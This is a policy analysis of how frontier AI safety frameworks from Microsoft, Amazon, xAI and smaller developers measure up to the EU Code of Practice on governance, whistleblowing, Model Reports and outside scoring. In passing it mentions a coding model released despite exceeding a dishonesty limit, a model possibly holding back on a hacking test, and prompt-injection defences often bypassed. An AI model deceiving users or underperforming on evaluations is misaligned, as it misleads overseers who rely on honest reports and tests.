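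It is also unclear whom the testing team reports to. If it reports to the senior vice president, the testers work for the person who wants to launch the model. A security chief is well placed to judge a model's hacking skills and the risk of weight theft, but would need specialist staff to question a virology result.

Amazon could fix most of this without creating a new post. It could make the Chief Security Officer responsible for monitoring the process, send the officer every result and provide a few experts who don't report to the model team. The 2025 framework is rated "partly met" because at least one executive from outside the model team is told about the most dangerous results.

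Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also describes a central Responsible AI Governance team. It works with similar teams across the company, which set requirements for the staff who build AI products and assess their progress. This seems to be a form of monitoring, but Amazon doesn't name an executive in charge of it, a board committee that oversees it or an audit function that checks it. As a listed company, Amazon has a board and auditors, but there is no public sign that it has made them responsible for the risks in its framework.

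### xAI's unnamed owners

xAI devotes one sentence to the subject. It designates "risk owners" and makes them responsible for "proactively mitigating identified risks". This covers the basic idea of ownership, but an outsider can't tell whether the owner of biological risk is the head of research or a junior engineer, or whether one person owns everything.

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate well above the company's own limit, and gave its reasons. Its framework doesn't specify who had the authority to accept those reasons, or whether anyone was responsible for questioning them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores xAI's procedure for such decisions at 10%, compared with 75% for both Microsoft's and Amazon's.

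### Staff, money and computing power

An executive who monitors risk can't do much without staff, so Measure 8.2 requires a company's management to oversee how it allocates people, money, information and computing power to everyone with responsibility for systemic risk. Computing power matters because testers compete for it with the teams training the next model.

The Code requires that resources for managing risk be appropriate to the risks, but it sets no minimum. None of the three 2025 frameworks contains this commitment. Outside its framework, Microsoft reports that its responsible AI community grew by 33% in about a year to more than 540 employees, over half of whom work on it full-time. Microsoft doesn't break this number down by risk, so it could include many specialists in fairness and few in biosecurity.

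### Risk culture

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". Samwald and colleagues give examples of what this looks like:

- leaders explain the framework to staff;
- people can challenge decisions about risk;
- incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and those who assess risk have enough independence to be unbiased;
- anonymous surveys find that staff know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so;
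- staff use the reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.

Most of these concern how people behave, which is hard to judge from a published policy. By January 2025, 99% of Microsoft's employees had completed an ethics course that covers responsible AI, but that is only weak evidence that an engineer would feel able to question a launch. An anonymous survey would be better evidence, but none of the three companies commits to running one on this subject.

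Amazon describes a strong culture of security, with principles such as "see something, say something", "when in doubt, escalate" and "no blame". These are good habits, but they appear in its appendix on security, so employees have clearer guidance on reporting an unprotected server than on raising a concern that the biology tests were too easy.

### Protection for staff who speak up

Microsoft lets employees anonymously report concerns about its framework and its AI governance in general, and promises to protect them from retaliation. xAI also promises anonymous reporting, but only for failures to follow its framework. The governance section of Amazon's framework has no equivalent.

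xAI goes further than Microsoft in one respect. It states that employees have whistleblower protections if they take concerns about "imminent threats to public safety" to government agencies, whereas Microsoft's framework mentions only its own reporting channels. The Code's list of good signs also covers reports to the authorities. A company with a healthy risk culture doesn't dismiss, demote, sue or otherwise punish people for giving the authorities information about systemic risks, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true.

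The word "imminent" makes xAI's protection narrower than the Code's. On paper, an employee who objected internally to the release of Grok Code Fast 1 would have been protected, because the model had exceeded a limit in the framework. But if xAI had ignored the complaint and the employee had then written to the AI Office, the protection might not have applied, because a coding model that lies under pressure isn't obviously an imminent threat to public safety.

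Employees may also have legal protection. Samwald and colleagues make clear that Measure 8.3 leaves in place any duties that companies have under the EU's whistleblower directive. Amazon's staff may therefore be protected even though its framework doesn't mention this, but they would have to look elsewhere to find out.

### Did the 2026 revisions name anyone?

Microsoft's February 2026 framework keeps the same posts. Its one new separation of roles is that the internal experts who decide whether to involve outside evaluators must be "independent from the model development team". Microsoft also now encourages all employees to report concerns and reinforces this in its annual ethics course. This is close to another of the Code's examples, informing workers about the whistleblower policy every year.

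xAI's June 2026 framework still refers to "risk owners" without naming posts, and now also makes them responsible for watching for critical incidents. Its governance section is a single paragraph about internal structures "designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws", with continuing legal and compliance reviews. Those reviews could cover part of the monitoring job, but xAI doesn't specify who carries them out or who sees the results.

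xAI also dropped its promises on whistleblowing. The 2025 commitments to anonymous reporting of non-adherence, protection from retaliation and protection for reports to government agencies are all gone. "Employee escalation" remains on a list of ways that incidents may come to light, and anonymous reporting channels are among the things that monitoring "may include". xAI may still protect its staff through internal policies, but the public promise was one of the firmest in its 2025 framework and employees can no longer point to it.

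### Is this just a matter of new labels?

Large companies could argue that Commitment 8 requires very little of them. They already have board committees, internal auditors, security chiefs and lawyers, and the Code lets them use an existing risk or audit committee. On this view, Microsoft and Amazon only need to write down which existing post does which job. The scores in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* give this some support. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 75% on governance, compared with 39% on risk analysis. The study suggests governance may score higher because other industries offer established models to copy.

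The argument works fairly well for oversight and assurance. Microsoft already has the committee and the auditors, and Amazon could probably assign both jobs to existing bodies.

The idea that the post already existed under another name is less convincing for monitoring. The same study gives eight of the twelve companies 0% for having an executive risk officer, and finds that none has a central function to coordinate all its work on AI risk. Even Anthropic, which scores highest with its Responsible Scaling Officer, leaves it unclear whether the officer should take decisions or challenge them. If companies already had such a post, at least a few would probably have described it clearly.

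Separating the roles also changes what happens when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a launch is three weeks away and the testers can't agree whether a model's help with a pathogen is "meaningful". If the head of the model team is the only executive who sees the dispute, the lower rating may well be adopted without challenge. An executive with separate staff and no responsibility for the launch can ask for another month of tests. The head of the model team may still get the lower rating, but has to argue for it with someone of similar rank.

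To hold that position, Amazon's Chief Security Officer or Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer would need to see every result, have their own experts and be able to take a disagreement to the board, as well as have a new label. xAI would need to do more, because it has not published any structure that it could relabel.

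## Reports to the AI Office and upkeep of the framework

The Code requires signatories to document their risk management so that a regulator can check it. Commitment 1 covers the framework itself, Commitment 7 a report on each model, and Commitment 10 the records behind both. In 2025 Microsoft and Amazon promised to review their frameworks regularly and publish some information about each frontier model, but neither they nor xAI promised to send a regulator anything.

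### What a framework must contain

Measure 1.1 requires a high-level description of everything a signatory does, or plans to do, to assess and reduce systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues also list some specific contents:

- the trigger points at which the company runs its lighter tests, and why it chose them;
- its criteria for accepting a risk, with the safeguards it needs at each tier;
- forecasts of when its models will reach higher tiers;
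- any influence that governments or other outsiders have on the decision to go ahead;
- who is responsible for what;
- how the company updates the framework and approves the new version.

The November edition of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, gives examples of possible trigger points. Its hypothetical developer runs light tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, after each later phase of training, and before it gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it. The template leaves a blank for each company to explain why it chose its trigger points.

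The company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market. It must then give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days. If a company notified the Commission on 1 March 2027 and planned to launch on 1 April, it would have to approve the framework by 18 March. The AI Office might not see it until 25 March, a week before the launch.

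### The yearly assessment

Measure 1.3 requires a company to assess, at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, whether its framework is still up to date and whether the company is still following it. The assessment must happen sooner if the company has reason to believe that the framework has become outdated or is not being followed, or that either will happen, for example after a serious incident.

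The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the company checks whether its processes suit its current models and the way it expects to develop and use models over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists each time it departed from the framework, gives the reasons, and plans a remedy if it could happen again.

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model exceeded the company's own limit for dishonesty, which would have been an obvious entry in an adherence assessment. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes the company for never directly acknowledging the breach. An assessment would have forced xAI to acknowledge it and then choose a remedy, such as retraining the model or writing an exception for coding models into the framework.

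But the AI Office might not have seen that assessment, because Measure 1.4 requires companies to give it only the framework and any updates. A company that found a breach and left its framework unchanged could keep the finding to itself until the AI Office asked for it.

Each update to a framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. Two changes xAI made between August and December 2025 show why the reasons matter. In December xAI replaced its threshold of a hundred deaths with the definition of catastrophic risk in California's law, which covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. That change is easy to explain. xAI also added that it encrypts its model weights, limits access by role and monitors for unauthorised transfers. It may have introduced these controls that autumn or had them for years without mentioning them, and the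 difference matters to anyone judging its earlier security.

### What goes into a Model Report

A Model Report applies a company's general framework to one model, and its central part is the justification for accepting the risk. Under Measure 7.2, the signatory must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large its safety margins are, how it reached the decision and under what conditions the justification would no longer hold.

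Those conditions could be very useful. In a Model Report on Grok Code Fast 1, for example, xAI would have had to state that widespread use as a general assistant would undermine its case for release. It could then have measured how customers used the model and updated the report if such use turned out to be widespread.

The report must also contain all test results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how the signatory ran and scored the tests. For each relevant test, the signatory provides at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which let the AI Office see details that a score leaves out. For instance, when Nova Premier failed a hacking challenge, a transcript could show whether it lacked the skill or had held back the last step.

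Five samples are enough to reveal a common problem but not a rare one. If something went wrong in half of a large set of transcripts, five random ones would include at least one example about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). If it went wrong in a tenth of them, the chance would be about 41%, and the AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. Under the Code, the AI Office can request more samples.

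The rest of the report covers the model's design and intended behaviour, its safeguards and their limitations, and its security. The signatory attaches any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. It also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so, and how future models may differ.

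### When the report is due

A company must send the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the company must immediately send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The Code doesn't require the company to wait for a reply, so if the AI Office receives a long technical report on launch day, it can only object after the release.

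The signatory must update its report if something materially undermines the report's justification, such as a serious incident, a new tool or a better test. It must also send an update at least every six months for each of its most capable models, unless the model hasn't changed, the signatory will release a more capable one within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

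Deliberate changes to models will probably cause the most work for companies that release quickly, because they must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing a materially changed model. METR quotes Commission guidelines under which everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run counts as the same model. The fine-tuned Grok 4.6 would therefore need an update to the report on Grok 4.5, which xAI had released 29 days earlier.

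Signatories may shorten their reports by referring to information they have already filed, and may cover several models in one report if the models' risk assessments depend on one another. Small and mid-sized companies may also give less detail.

### Records and public summaries

Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of each model's architecture, its integration into products, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. For Grok 4.5, this period runs until at least July 2036. Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for choosing particular methods, though they need not collect this material in one place until the AI Office requests it.

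The public is entitled to much less than the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. In the Model Reports they send to the AI Office, they may redact only what national security law requires.

Developers could reasonably worry about submitting Model Reports, because a complete set would contain security details and examples of dangerous outputs from several leading companies, making it a valuable target for spies. The Code allows companies to submit reports through a secure channel, but this doesn't eliminate the risk. However, a regulator that sees only what a company is willing to publish can't check much.

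### What the 2025 frameworks promised

| What the Code requires | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger points for lighter tests, with reasons (Measure 1.1) | Met on paper for the models it screens | Partly met | Not met |
| Process for updating the framework (Measure 1.1) | Met on paper | Partly met | Not met |
| Yearly assessment of adequacy (Measure 1.3) | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
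| Yearly assessment of adherence (Measure 1.3) | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| Changelog, version number and date (Measure 1.3) | Met on paper | Not met | Partly met: date only |
| Unredacted framework for the AI Office (Measure 1.4) | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Model Reports and updates (Commitment 7) | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Ten years of records (Measure 10.1) | Partly met: documents its tests but gives no period | Not met | Not met |
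| Public summaries (Measure 10.2) | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met, for the framework |

Microsoft promises an "explicit discussion" every six months of how its framework may need to improve, which is twice as often as the Code requires. The changelog in the 2025 version has only one entry because it was the first version. Besides its annual review, Amazon promises to update its framework as needed after significant technological developments.

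Both promises are about whether the framework is adequate. Microsoft's internal auditors could check whether the company follows its framework, though it doesn't say how often they will. Amazon expects its governance programme to provide "visibility" into adherence, which is less than an assessment. Only xAI explicitly mentions reviewing its own adherence, but it lists this among the things it "may publish". Read leniently, this could mean that xAI promises the regular review and only its publication is optional.

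Microsoft was already preparing much of the material that a Model Report requires. In its deployment recommendation to executives, Microsoft argues that safeguards have reduced the risk enough and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, which is fairly close to the Code's reasons for proceeding. Microsoft would have to add its safety margins and the conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold, and then send the document to the AI Office.

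Microsoft promises to publish information on each model's capabilities, limitations, tests and risk classification. Amazon promises to publish information about its safety and security evaluations when it launches a frontier model, in documents such as service cards (short public descriptions of a model). Amazon sets no minimum amount of information, so a single paragraph in a service card would keep the promise.

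### How much of a Model Report would Grok 4's card fill?

xAI reports results from eleven tests in its Grok 4 model card, which is seven pages long, plus references. The table compares the card with the contents of a Model Report.

| Part of a Model Report | What the card contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design and training | Broad types of data and training methods; no architecture | Partly filled |
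| Use | Consumer apps and a service for businesses; nothing on xAI's own use | Partly filled |
| Intended behaviour | Topics to refuse, and a link to the standing instructions in its consumer products | Partly filled |
| Reasons for accepting the risk | A conclusion that overall risk is low, with brief reasons | Partly filled |
| Safety margins, and conditions that would change the conclusion | Nothing explicit | Empty |
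| Account of the release decision | Nothing | Empty |
| Risk models and estimates | "Low risk", and a reference to the framework's critical steps | Partly filled |
| Test results and methods | Scores, scoring methods, and human baselines for two biology tests | Mostly filled |
| Random samples from each test | Nothing | Empty |
| Testers' access and resources | Nothing | Empty |
| Safeguards and their limitations | Refusal policy, standing instructions and filters; little on limitations | Partly filled |
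| Security | Nothing | Empty |
| Plans for the next six months | A remark that xAI is exploring more safeguards | Nearly empty |
| External reports | A mention of outside cyber tests, without a report | Empty |

The test results are the strongest part. They include the persuasion test MakeMeSay, although xAI's framework didn't list manipulation as a risk. But a Model Report must also compare the risk with and without safeguards. xAI writes that its standing instructions "sharply" reduce deception, yet it publishes only Grok 4's score with those instructions in place, so readers can't tell how large the reduction is.

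Outside evidence would also have been useful alongside xAI's very low figures for harmful answers. The *Grok 4* page in Microsoft's catalogue for cloud customers describes the model as less aligned than the others Microsoft had evaluated and offered in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. The two companies may have used different tests or instructions, and much harmful content has nothing to do with systemic risk. Still, if such a finding suggested that xAI's assessment was materially inaccurate, xAI would have to update its Model Report.

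xAI wrote its model card for the public, so judging it as a Model Report is a little unfair. The card does much better as a summary under Measure 10.2. It describes the test results and safeguards at a high level, and mainly lacks the security measures.

The card was late by the Code's standards, though. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and didn't respond when Fortune (2025) asked whether a card existed. The card is dated 20 August, but a Model Report would have been due by 30 July even with the longest permitted delay. xAI broke no EU rule, because the duties didn't yet apply to Grok 4.

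Later cards are more detailed. xAI assesses CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation separately in the card for Grok 4.20. SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5 is more than twenty pages long and has a section on how well the model helps with research and development. These additions mostly strengthen the part on tests, which was already the most detailed.

### The headings in METR's example

METR's template also shows what the 2025 frameworks left out. The August 2025 edition from METR has several headings with no counterpart in Microsoft's, Amazon's or xAI's documents:

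- "Similarly safe or safer models", on when a new model can skip some duties;
- "Estimated timelines to higher tiers";
- "Independent external assessors";
- "Safety and security model reports", on their contents and updates;
- "Allocation of appropriate resources";
- "Record keeping";
- "Framework assessment triggers" and "Framework assessment contents".

METR points out that a framework need not discuss Model Reports or record keeping. Commitments 7 and 10 require signatories to provide Model Reports and keep records whether or not their frameworks mention them. However, Measure 1.1 requires the framework itself to include forecasts.

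Copying METR's headings would not be enough either, because a company could fill in every section of the template and still have weak thresholds. Commitment 1 requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, and METR states in the November edition that it does not believe its own example is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

METR's changelog also records that the Code's drafters reduced the requirements for public transparency and added detail to the Model Reports between the third draft and the final text. This moved information from the public to the regulator, so outsiders now depend more on the AI Office to read what it receives.

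### What is known about filings

Very little about the filings to the AI Office is public. The European Commission doesn't list the frameworks or Model Reports it has received on its page about the Code, and filings fall under Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects confidential information. The Commission does mention a taskforce on that page, chaired by the AI Office, in which signatories work on applying the Code consistently.

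The public therefore doesn't know whether Microsoft, Amazon or xAI has filed a Model Report, or whether any filing was late or incomplete. The AI Office's requests for information in August 2026 don't settle this either. They covered some of the information that Model Reports should contain, but the AI Office may have wanted more detail or written to companies that hadn't signed the Code.

The companies could clear up some of this themselves. The Code lets a signatory submit its Model Report through a public link, and a company that prefers to keep the contents private could still announce the date it filed.

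## Frameworks of smaller developers and outside assessments

Microsoft and Amazon can adapt their existing committees, auditors and security systems. Cohere, NVIDIA, G42, Naver and Magic, which build less prominent models, have also published frameworks, some of which barely overlap with the Code. Outside groups have scored these frameworks along with the better-known ones. The scores are relevant to a wider dispute about whether the Code's requirements match what companies were already doing or go well beyond it.

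### Five more frameworks

The table gives the basic facts. The entries for Naver and Magic follow the December 2025 edition of METR's comparison of twelve frameworks.

| Developer | Date | Risks covered | Form of the threshold | Signed the Code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | February 2025 | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination, insecure code | No significant decline from the previous model | Yes |
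| NVIDIA | August 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Five risk categories and a hazard score | No |
| G42 | February 2025 | Biological threats, cyber offence | Capability thresholds | No |
| Naver | By December 2025 | Loss of control, misuse such as biochemical weapons | No capability thresholds | No |
| Magic | By December 2025 | Cyber offence, automated AI research, self-replication, possibly biological weapons | Illustrative capability levels | No |

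Cohere sells language models to businesses. In its framework, Cohere (2025) divides risks into malicious use and harmful outputs in ordinary use, such as a summary of job applications that leads an employer to discriminate. Before a significant release, an outside firm tries to break into the software package that contains the model. Red teams may also include outsiders, such as NIST. The Chief Scientist makes the final decision on a launch. Cohere's measures for handling incidents are more limited. It closes abusive accounts where it can see how people use its models, but many customers run the models on their own systems and must monitor use themselves.

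The chip maker NVIDIA says it is not developing any frontier models, which it defines as models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence. A model could therefore pass the EU's compute threshold without being a frontier model under NVIDIA's definition. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) places each model in one of five categories according to its use, capabilities and autonomy. A frontier model goes in the top category and needs approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. If NVIDIA restricts the model to a well-defined use, the model can drop to the fourth category, where the leader of a business unit can approve it. NVIDIA describes red teaming but doesn't promise that outsiders will do it. To handle incidents, it suggests safety drills, withdrawing a model and sharing information with the authorities, but it presents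 most of these as options.

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, published its framework on 6 February 2025. It sets capability thresholds for biological threats and cyberattacks. For example, a model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon. G42 (2025) names the four people who lead its governance board, including its general counsel and its head of technology risk, and makes the board responsible for incident response. G42 also promises annual external reviews of whether it follows the framework, which differ from outside tests of a model.

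Naver, a South Korean internet company, has an unusually specific testing schedule. It evaluates its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. But METR finds no capability thresholds or provisions for protecting model weights in Naver's framework, so it is unclear which test result would make the company tighten its security. The framework does include conditions for halting deployment.

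Magic, which develops coding models, promises to create detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deploys a frontier coding model. Its biological threshold is similar to those of larger companies and is met if a model could help a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent or an expert make a novel threat. But Magic calls its capability levels "illustrative", and METR finds that the framework has conditions for halting development but none for halting deployment.

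Judging by the scores in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, neither Naver nor Magic describes an outside check on whether its safeguards against misuse work. The paper is by SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management.

### How NVIDIA scores a hazard

NVIDIA is the only one of these developers with a formula for risk:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

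Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2, so the score runs from 1 to 64. A hazard scores higher if it is harder to detect or predict. The score lets engineers compare very different problems and see how much a safeguard helps. For instance, limiting how many requests a user can make slows the onset of harm.

The formula works poorly for catastrophes, though, because it doesn't count how many people a hazard would hurt. A very unlikely event can't score above 16 (1 × 4 × 4), even if it would kill millions. A frequent fault with sudden, permanent effects also scores 16 if it is localised and easy to detect (4 × 4 × 1). The Code calls for the severity of the harm, which would clearly separate the two.

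Simkin and colleagues also give an example in which safeguards reduce the risk of disinformation from 49 to 5. No combination of the permitted values produces 49, so the example is probably only a template.

NVIDIA names manipulation as a hazard, which Microsoft, Amazon and xAI did not do in 2025. It doesn't list loss of control, but it treats autonomy as a reason to put a model in a higher category.

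### Cohere's different idea of a framework

The Microsoft, Amazon and xAI frameworks mainly address disasters that could harm people who have never used the companies' products. Cohere wrote its framework for customers such as banks and hospitals, which want to know whether a model will leak their data or write insecure code. When announcing the framework, Cohere (2025) described its approach as "not focused on speculative risks" but on practical challenges for businesses and governments.

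This affects how Cohere decides whether a model is ready. Its "bright line" is that tests show no significant regressions from previous versions. This is almost the opposite of the Code's exemption for similarly safe models, which applies only if the new model is no more capable in the relevant ways. A new model that was much better at virology would pass Cohere's test, because an improvement is not a regression, but it would not qualify for the Code's exemption.

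Cohere justifies avoiding thresholds for catastrophic risks by arguing that studies of biological risk rarely cover the steps after someone obtains information, and don't systematically compare language models with other sources, such as the internet. These were reasonable complaints in February 2025, but better evidence has since started to appear, such as Amazon's uplift study of Nova 2.0 Lite.

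Cohere also considers it unlikely that someone would use its models to write malware, because businesses usually control what their staff do with such tools. This reasoning is plausible for an honest customer with a careless employee, but it offers little reassurance about a malicious customer or someone who steals the weights.

If Cohere placed a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it would have to assess all four specified risks, whatever it thought of the research. Its framework partly covers cyber offence and does not meet the Code's requirements on the other three. But the framework rates the likelihood and severity of its example harms, a format the Code accepts for risk estimates. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published nothing similar. SaferAI gives Cohere its highest score for prioritising risks by likelihood and severity, even though Cohere comes last overall. Cohere could reuse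 this format but would need to apply it to different risks.

### Signatories without a framework

Eight of the original Seoul companies signed the whole Code. Of these, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had published a framework, but Mistral AI and IBM had not.

SaferAI lists Mistral AI among six companies that promised a framework in Seoul and hadn't published one. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that IBM was one of the first 26 companies to sign the Code. SaferAI doesn't list IBM among the companies with a framework or among those without one, and IBM isn't among METR's twelve. It may have published something that neither organisation considered comparable.

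Signing the Code doesn't necessarily fill this gap, because a signatory's framework goes to the AI Office and not always to the public. Mistral AI could therefore comply fully with Commitment 1 and still not keep its Seoul promise to publish.

### Lighter duties for small companies

The Code makes some duties easier for small and medium-sized enterprises, which under EU law generally have fewer than 250 employees, and for "small mid-caps", which generally have fewer than 750. Both categories also have limits on turnover or assets. These companies get a simpler governance structure, shorter Model Reports and help with finding outside evaluators, but they must still complete every step of the process. A start-up with 40 employees and a model above the compute threshold still has to assess the four specified risks, set tiers for them and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

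Few companies of this size can afford to train such a model, but some AI start-ups can, because they have a great deal of investors' money despite little revenue and few staff. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA are far too large to benefit. Cohere and Mistral AI would have to check their latest figures, since a fast-growing company can exceed the limits within a year or two.

For many small developers, the exemptions that depend on the model will matter more, especially the one from Commitment 6 for models less capable than one that is free to download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that downloadable models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A developer more than a year behind the frontier could therefore expect this exemption for most of its models. Large companies with weak models can use it too, so it isn't really a small-company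 exemption. It still makes sense, because the danger depends more on the model than on the size of its developer.

### SaferAI's scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers the same twelve companies as METR's comparison. SaferAI scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The criteria fall into four dimensions that count equally. One researcher initially scored governance and another scored the other three dimensions, then two more checked all 780 scores.

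| Developer | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
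| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |

Anthropic scores highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%.

The scores for each dimension are more informative than the totals. xAI and NVIDIA both get 16% overall, but xAI is well above the median for identifying risks and has by far the lowest score for treating them. SaferAI considers xAI's five-step model of how someone could obtain a biological or chemical weapon the best risk model published in any framework. It gives xAI 0% for its security measures, compared with 74% for Amazon and 49% for Microsoft. This broadly agrees with the comparison against the Code, in which xAI was relatively good at explaining what could go wrong but vague about how it would protect its models.

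Small differences in the totals mean very little. The middle steps on SaferAI's scale are 25 points apart. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one score by a step would add about 0.4 points to the total, so five slightly more generous judgements could bring xAI level with Microsoft.

Some of those judgements are debatable. SaferAI finds that no company sets a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a minimum refusal rate, but xAI's 1-in-20 limit on restricted biology and chemistry questions looks like one. SaferAI may have discounted it because of the hedge in xAI's introduction.

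### What the scores leave out

SaferAI judges companies against its own benchmark, which it describes as aspirational and bases on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Some criteria resemble the Code's Measures, but SaferAI leaves a proper mapping to the Code for future work, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company meets 18% of the Code.

SaferAI's criteria can differ sharply from the Code's requirements. SaferAI wants companies to state the maximum risk they will accept as a combination of probability and severity, and no company scores more than 10% for this. The Code instead requires the limit to be a tier defined by a model's capabilities. Microsoft's four levels meet much of that requirement but score zero on SaferAI's criterion.

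SaferAI also assesses whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could score well for clear thresholds even if it set them so high that no dangerous model would cross them. Because SaferAI reads only frameworks, it gives no credit for practices that a company describes elsewhere or keeps private.

The study also has a possible conflict of interest. SaferAI discloses in it that it helped write G42's framework, which ranks third of the twelve. G42 also credits METR with helping. The high score may simply mean that expert advice improved the framework, but a framework written with SaferAI's help is also likely to fit SaferAI's criteria.

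Other raters reach different results. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which looks at much more than frameworks, also gives Google DeepMind 20% but gives Meta only 5%.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, used very similar criteria for part of its assessment. In the July 2025 edition of the institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), xAI scored only 5%. Nearly all of that came from its coverage of known risks, and it scored 0% for justifying why it left out other risks. At the time, xAI had published only its February draft. The rise to 22% in SaferAI's study is probably due in large part to the final version of August 2025. But Meta's score for the same dimension fell from 33% to 23%, so changes in the scoring may also have contributed.

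### Did the Code write down existing practice?

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in the month the Code came out that the Code's minimum standard "goes far beyond current industry practices". As evidence, it said that almost no companies had defined how much risk they would accept, and that fewer than half of the firms in another assessment reported substantive tests for dangers such as bioterrorism.

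This evidence comes from what companies publish, so it may make their practices look worse than they are. METR reads the published frameworks more favourably. It quotes the Code's Measures alongside passages from the companies' documents and finds many of the Measures' elements in most of those documents. The next table compares METR's counts with SaferAI's scores for roughly the same practices.

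| Practice | Frameworks that include it, according to METR | SaferAI's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 of 12 | Highest score is 40% |
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 get 10% or less for numerical thresholds |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 get 10% or less for frequency |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Highest score is 50% |
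| Drawing out a model's full abilities | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 get 0% for matching realistic attackers |

Both sides can cite the same twelve companies because METR checks whether a framework includes a practice, whereas SaferAI checks how precisely the company commits to it. If a company commits to testing "regularly", its framework addresses frequency but doesn't specify when the next test is due. The Code often requires that kind of detail, including trigger points for tests, measurable tiers and reports within a fixed number of days. SaferAI's scores are therefore the better guide to how much work companies had left to meet the Code, and they support CSET's view.

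Most of these practices existed before the Code, though. Anthropic already based its testing schedule on both time and increases in computing power, and is the only company to score 100% for this. Amazon scores highest on security measures. G42 scores 90% for describing how secure a model must be at each level of capability, while OpenAI scores 10%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from the existing frameworks would score 54%, 20 points more than Anthropic and three times the median.

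Even a leading laboratory can be well ahead on one Commitment and behind on another. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 with several layers of protection against biological and chemical misuse, including refusal training, real-time monitoring and action against individual accounts. But OpenAI's framework doesn't tie its security controls to a recognised standard such as RAND's security levels.

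A precedent makes it harder for other companies to claim that a practice is impossible, but it doesn't make the practice easy to copy. Amazon's security measures rely on systems it built for its cloud business over many years. A start-up could rent some of that protection but would still need staff to control access to the model weights and check its own employees. Other precedents are easier to follow. A company could adopt Naver's rule about testing every three months by adding one sentence to its framework, although carrying out the tests takes more work.

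Some of the Code's requirements had no precedent in any of the twelve frameworks. SaferAI gave every company 0% on the criterion of committing not to interfere with external evaluators' findings. The Code protects those findings by limiting retaliation and delays to publication. No company published the probability and severity of the scenarios in its risk models.

The Code can also go beyond existing practice by requiring stronger versions of safeguards that companies already use. All twelve companies describe some protection for released models, but the Code requires protection that is "sufficiently robust" under attack. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who had ten attempts could still get past models' defences against prompt injection about half the time. A company that already has filters might still need much better ones.

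Existing practice is also hard to separate from reactions to the Code. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, so much of the industry's written practice was only a few months old when the Code appeared. The texts that METR and SaferAI compared include some from after July 2025, such as those of xAI and NVIDIA. If one of these resembles the Code, the company may already have had the practice, or it may have adopted it after reading the Code.
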